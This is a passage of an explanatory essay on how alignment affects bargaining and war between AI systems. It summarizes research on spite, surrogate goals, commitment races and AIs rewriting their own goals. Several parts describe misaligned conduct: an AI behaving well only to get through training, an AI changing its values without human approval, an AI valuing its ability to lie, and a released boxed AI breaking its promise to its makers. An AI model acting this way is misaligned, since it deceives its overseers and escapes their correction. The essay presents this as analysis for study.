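A less spiteful AI may also get worse terms. When only A was spiteful, the range moved in A's favor, so training the spite out of A moves it back. Macé and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of making aligned AIs less spiteful, but they expect it to be fairly small because other AIs may not know enough about A's training to notice the change, or may have made their own commitments without considering how spiteful A is.

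Unaligned AIs might even have less to fight about than aligned ones. AIs could acquire many different goals by accident, but Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all the alignment failures that actually happen, across civilizations, produce similar goals. If two AIs both want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, and don't care who makes them, they have no reason to fight. But they would be rivals if each wanted to own the most paperclips itself.

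Even if alignment affects conflict only through values, it doesn't always make conflict less likely. An AI aligned with patient, tolerant makers is probably safer to meet than most unaligned AIs, but one aligned with vengeful conquerors could easily be more dangerous than an unaligned AI whose goal is to count sand.

### Wars that the makers would have rejected

In a companion to the piece on why AGIs might fight, Clifton and colleagues ask whether alignment is enough to prevent wars that an AI's overseers, on reflection, wouldn't have approved of when they deployed it. Two things have to go wrong for aligned AIs to fight such a war.

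1. An AI lacks some skill it needs for cooperation, or misunderstands what its overseers want. For example, it may know how bad they think a war would be, but not how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem.
2. Consulting the overseers doesn't prevent the war.

The second failure is possible because an AI and its overseers can make the same mistake. Suppose the AI honestly advises its overseers to commit to fighting anyone who asks for more than 40 units, and they agree. Their rivals get similar advice from their own AI and take it. The two sides then go to war, and people don't stop it, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they decide that leaving it to the AIs is still their best chance.

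An aligned AI that saw a war coming would warn its overseers. But leaders might trust an AI with a war even though it can't foresee one, because they overestimate how well it can forecast a catastrophe. This mistake becomes less likely as AIs improve, so it is mainly a danger early on. It affects civilizations that meet much later only if it leaves behind a commitment that nobody can cancel.

Having to consult its makers can also affect the risk of war by slowing an AI down, even if it doesn't change what the AI wants. Suppose A must ask its makers before it makes an irrevocable commitment, and B answers to nobody. If B visibly commits to demanding 60 units while A's makers are still deliberating, A does best to accept 40, which leaves it poorer but avoids war. If neither AI has to consult, both may commit to demanding 60 before either sees what the other is doing. If both have to, they have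 more time to notice that danger.

Makers can also speed up commitments. A government that fears losing power, for example, may push its AI into a commitment that the AI would have put off.

### Making unaligned AIs less warlike

Clifton and colleagues also argue that developers who fail to align their AI may still be able to make conflict less likely, for example by not training it to value other agents' losses.

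Suppose developers train two AIs side by side and keep whichever scores higher. Both would normally score 10, but one finds a way to lower the other's score by 3 points while losing 1 point itself. It wins 9 to 7, so the developers keep the AI that sabotaged the other. If they had judged each AI only by its own score, the sabotage would have counted against it.

The developers can see that this contest rewards harming rivals without predicting exactly what the AIs will end up wanting. Clifton and colleagues compare this to human evolution. From the contests that humans' ancestors faced, an observer could have seen that humans would sometimes want to help or harm each other, even though the observer might not have been able to predict precisely what humans would care about.

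Training can also leave an AI with a preference for harsh punishment. Suppose several AIs learn to cooperate because each would punish any cheater forever. Nobody cheats, so the AIs never carry out the punishment and never learn in training that it is excessive. Macé and colleagues suggest that an AI might come to want such punishments for their own sake, since this could be simpler than working out each time whether punishing would do any good.

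They aren't confident that developers can prevent this in an AI that turns out unaligned. If an AI's early motives persist as its final goals, changing its early training could have a lasting effect. But developers would have to make the change before the AI starts behaving well just to get through training, because after that its behavior no longer reveals its goals. If early motives don't last, the final goals will depend on what training rewards and which goals the AI learns most easily, and developers may have less influence.

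If such training works, two unaligned AIs could have values that make one much more willing to fight than the other.

### A safety rule that blocks a way to limit harm

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which an effort to keep an AI aligned takes away one of its bargaining tools. Developers who worry about misalignment might forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. Adopting a surrogate goal, such as the hatred of green asteroids that diverted threats away from B's real interests, is a change of values, so it would need approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

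Two AIs with the same goals each face the threat from the green-asteroid example. The first has those goals because its makers aligned it, and they also gave it the rule. The second acquired the goals by accident and has no such rule, so it can adopt the surrogate goal, which cuts its average loss from 35 units to 10. The first AI can't do this if nobody is available to approve the change. In that case, alignment has made its conflicts more destructive, even though it has the same goals as the second AI.

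The rule could matter even if its makers' descendants are flourishing. An AI probe on the edge of an expanding civilization may be hundreds of millions of light-years from home. If it needs approval from home before adopting a surrogate goal, the answer may come long after the negotiation is over.

Proponents of the convergence claim could reply that obeying the rule is one of the first AI's values, so the two AIs don't have the same values. But if every rule that affects how an AI bargains counts as a value, then the claim that alignment works only through values is true by definition, and we learn nothing about the world from it.

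A better reply is that the problem is easy to fix. The Center suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it can't reach any humans. An aligned superintelligence could also foresee the problem and ask permission while its makers are still nearby. The example is therefore a weak reason to expect mature aligned civilizations to bargain badly, but it shows that their bargaining can depend on what their makers thought to allow.

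### Goals that an AI chooses in order to bargain

So far, an AI's values and its skill at bargaining have been separate things. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a capable AI may change its own goals in order to bargain better. (A utility function is a complete description of what an agent wants and how much.) They think an AI will usually do this only under three conditions:

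- It expects the change to serve its old goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can see at least part of what it wants.

The first condition can hold if others respond to the AI's goals themselves, because the AI then can't get the same result by keeping its old goals and acting as if it had the new ones. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the AI values unless it really changes what it wants.

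In one example, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. One is an AI that has given itself an overwhelming dislike of receiving less than $80. An ordinary opponent that sees this will probably accept $20. But if both agents are AIs that have changed themselves this way, each insists on $80 and both get nothing.

A visible inability to lie can also backfire. Suppose an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. If it can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so an attacker will take silence as a sign of weakness and destroy the castle. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and only raids the surrounding fields. The AI may prefer a guaranteed raid to an even chance of losing the castle.

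A series of such changes can also ruin an AI's original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer build trust by each giving equal weight to both products. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their new standards, the extra thumbtacks they can make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximizer accepts both changes willingly and ends up hating paperclips. It could have protected its original goal by refusing any later change that was bad for paperclips, but the thumbtack maximizer would then have had less reason to trust it.

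Spite can be a tactic of this kind. An AI that visibly makes itself spiteful shifts the bargaining range in its own favor, but if both sides do this and go far enough, no deal remains that both would accept. The resulting war comes from their values, but they chose those values for the same reason that agents rush to make commitments. In this case, values and bargaining competence aren't separate causes of conflict, as the convergence claim assumes they are.

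Alignment could affect how often this happens. The rule against changing an AI's values prevents it from adopting a surrogate goal, but also from making itself spiteful. An unaligned AI with no such rule could do either. A rule that allowed surrogate goals but forbade spite would be safer than a general ban, though overseers would need to be able to tell the two apart.

Intense competition might push AIs towards similar goals, whatever they wanted at first. Miller and colleagues consider a world in which many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive. In this world, even a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AIs can't agree to compete less. Each AI has to give up more and more of its original goals for goals that make others treat it well. If one set of goals is best for this, every survivor will have nearly that set, and it will no longer matter much which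 AIs were originally aligned.

Miller and colleagues stress that this might not happen. Aggressive AIs do well among passive ones and badly among each other, so a mixture may persist. In the 60/40 game, an AI that always asks for 60 and one that always asks for 40 do equally well when each kind makes up half the population. If AIs are then matched at random, a quarter of meetings end in war. A civilization that rules millions of galaxies before it meets anyone faces much less pressure, so it could keep most of its original goals.

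### Skill without kindness

Even where superior bargaining skill prevents war, it doesn't protect the weak. Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, criticizes people who expect an AI using such a theory to leave humanity a few stars out of general cooperativeness. Such an agent cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent normally defects, because the rock will cooperate either way.

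Fearon's reasoning leads to much the same conclusion. If the stronger side is certain to win and would lose only 1 of the 100 units by fighting, it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 99. Even if the two sides bargain perfectly and avoid a war, the weaker side will get at most 1 unit.

People might hope to make a deal with an AI while they still control it. Suppose they have a paperclip maximizer locked in a box, and offer to release it if it will give them half the universe. They examine its code, can't fully understand it, and release it because they think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word. Soares points out that they would have released an AI that planned to break its word on the same evidence, and that AI would get twice as many paperclips. The AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if the humans can tell whether it will, and refuse to release it if it won't.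 He suspects that anyone who understood an AI that well could build an aligned one instead.

Soares allows that an unaligned AI might store scans of human brains in case it later meets aliens who would trade for them. Those aliens might then give the scanned people a small region to live in. The AI would be making a skillful trade, but the people would survive because of the aliens' compassion.
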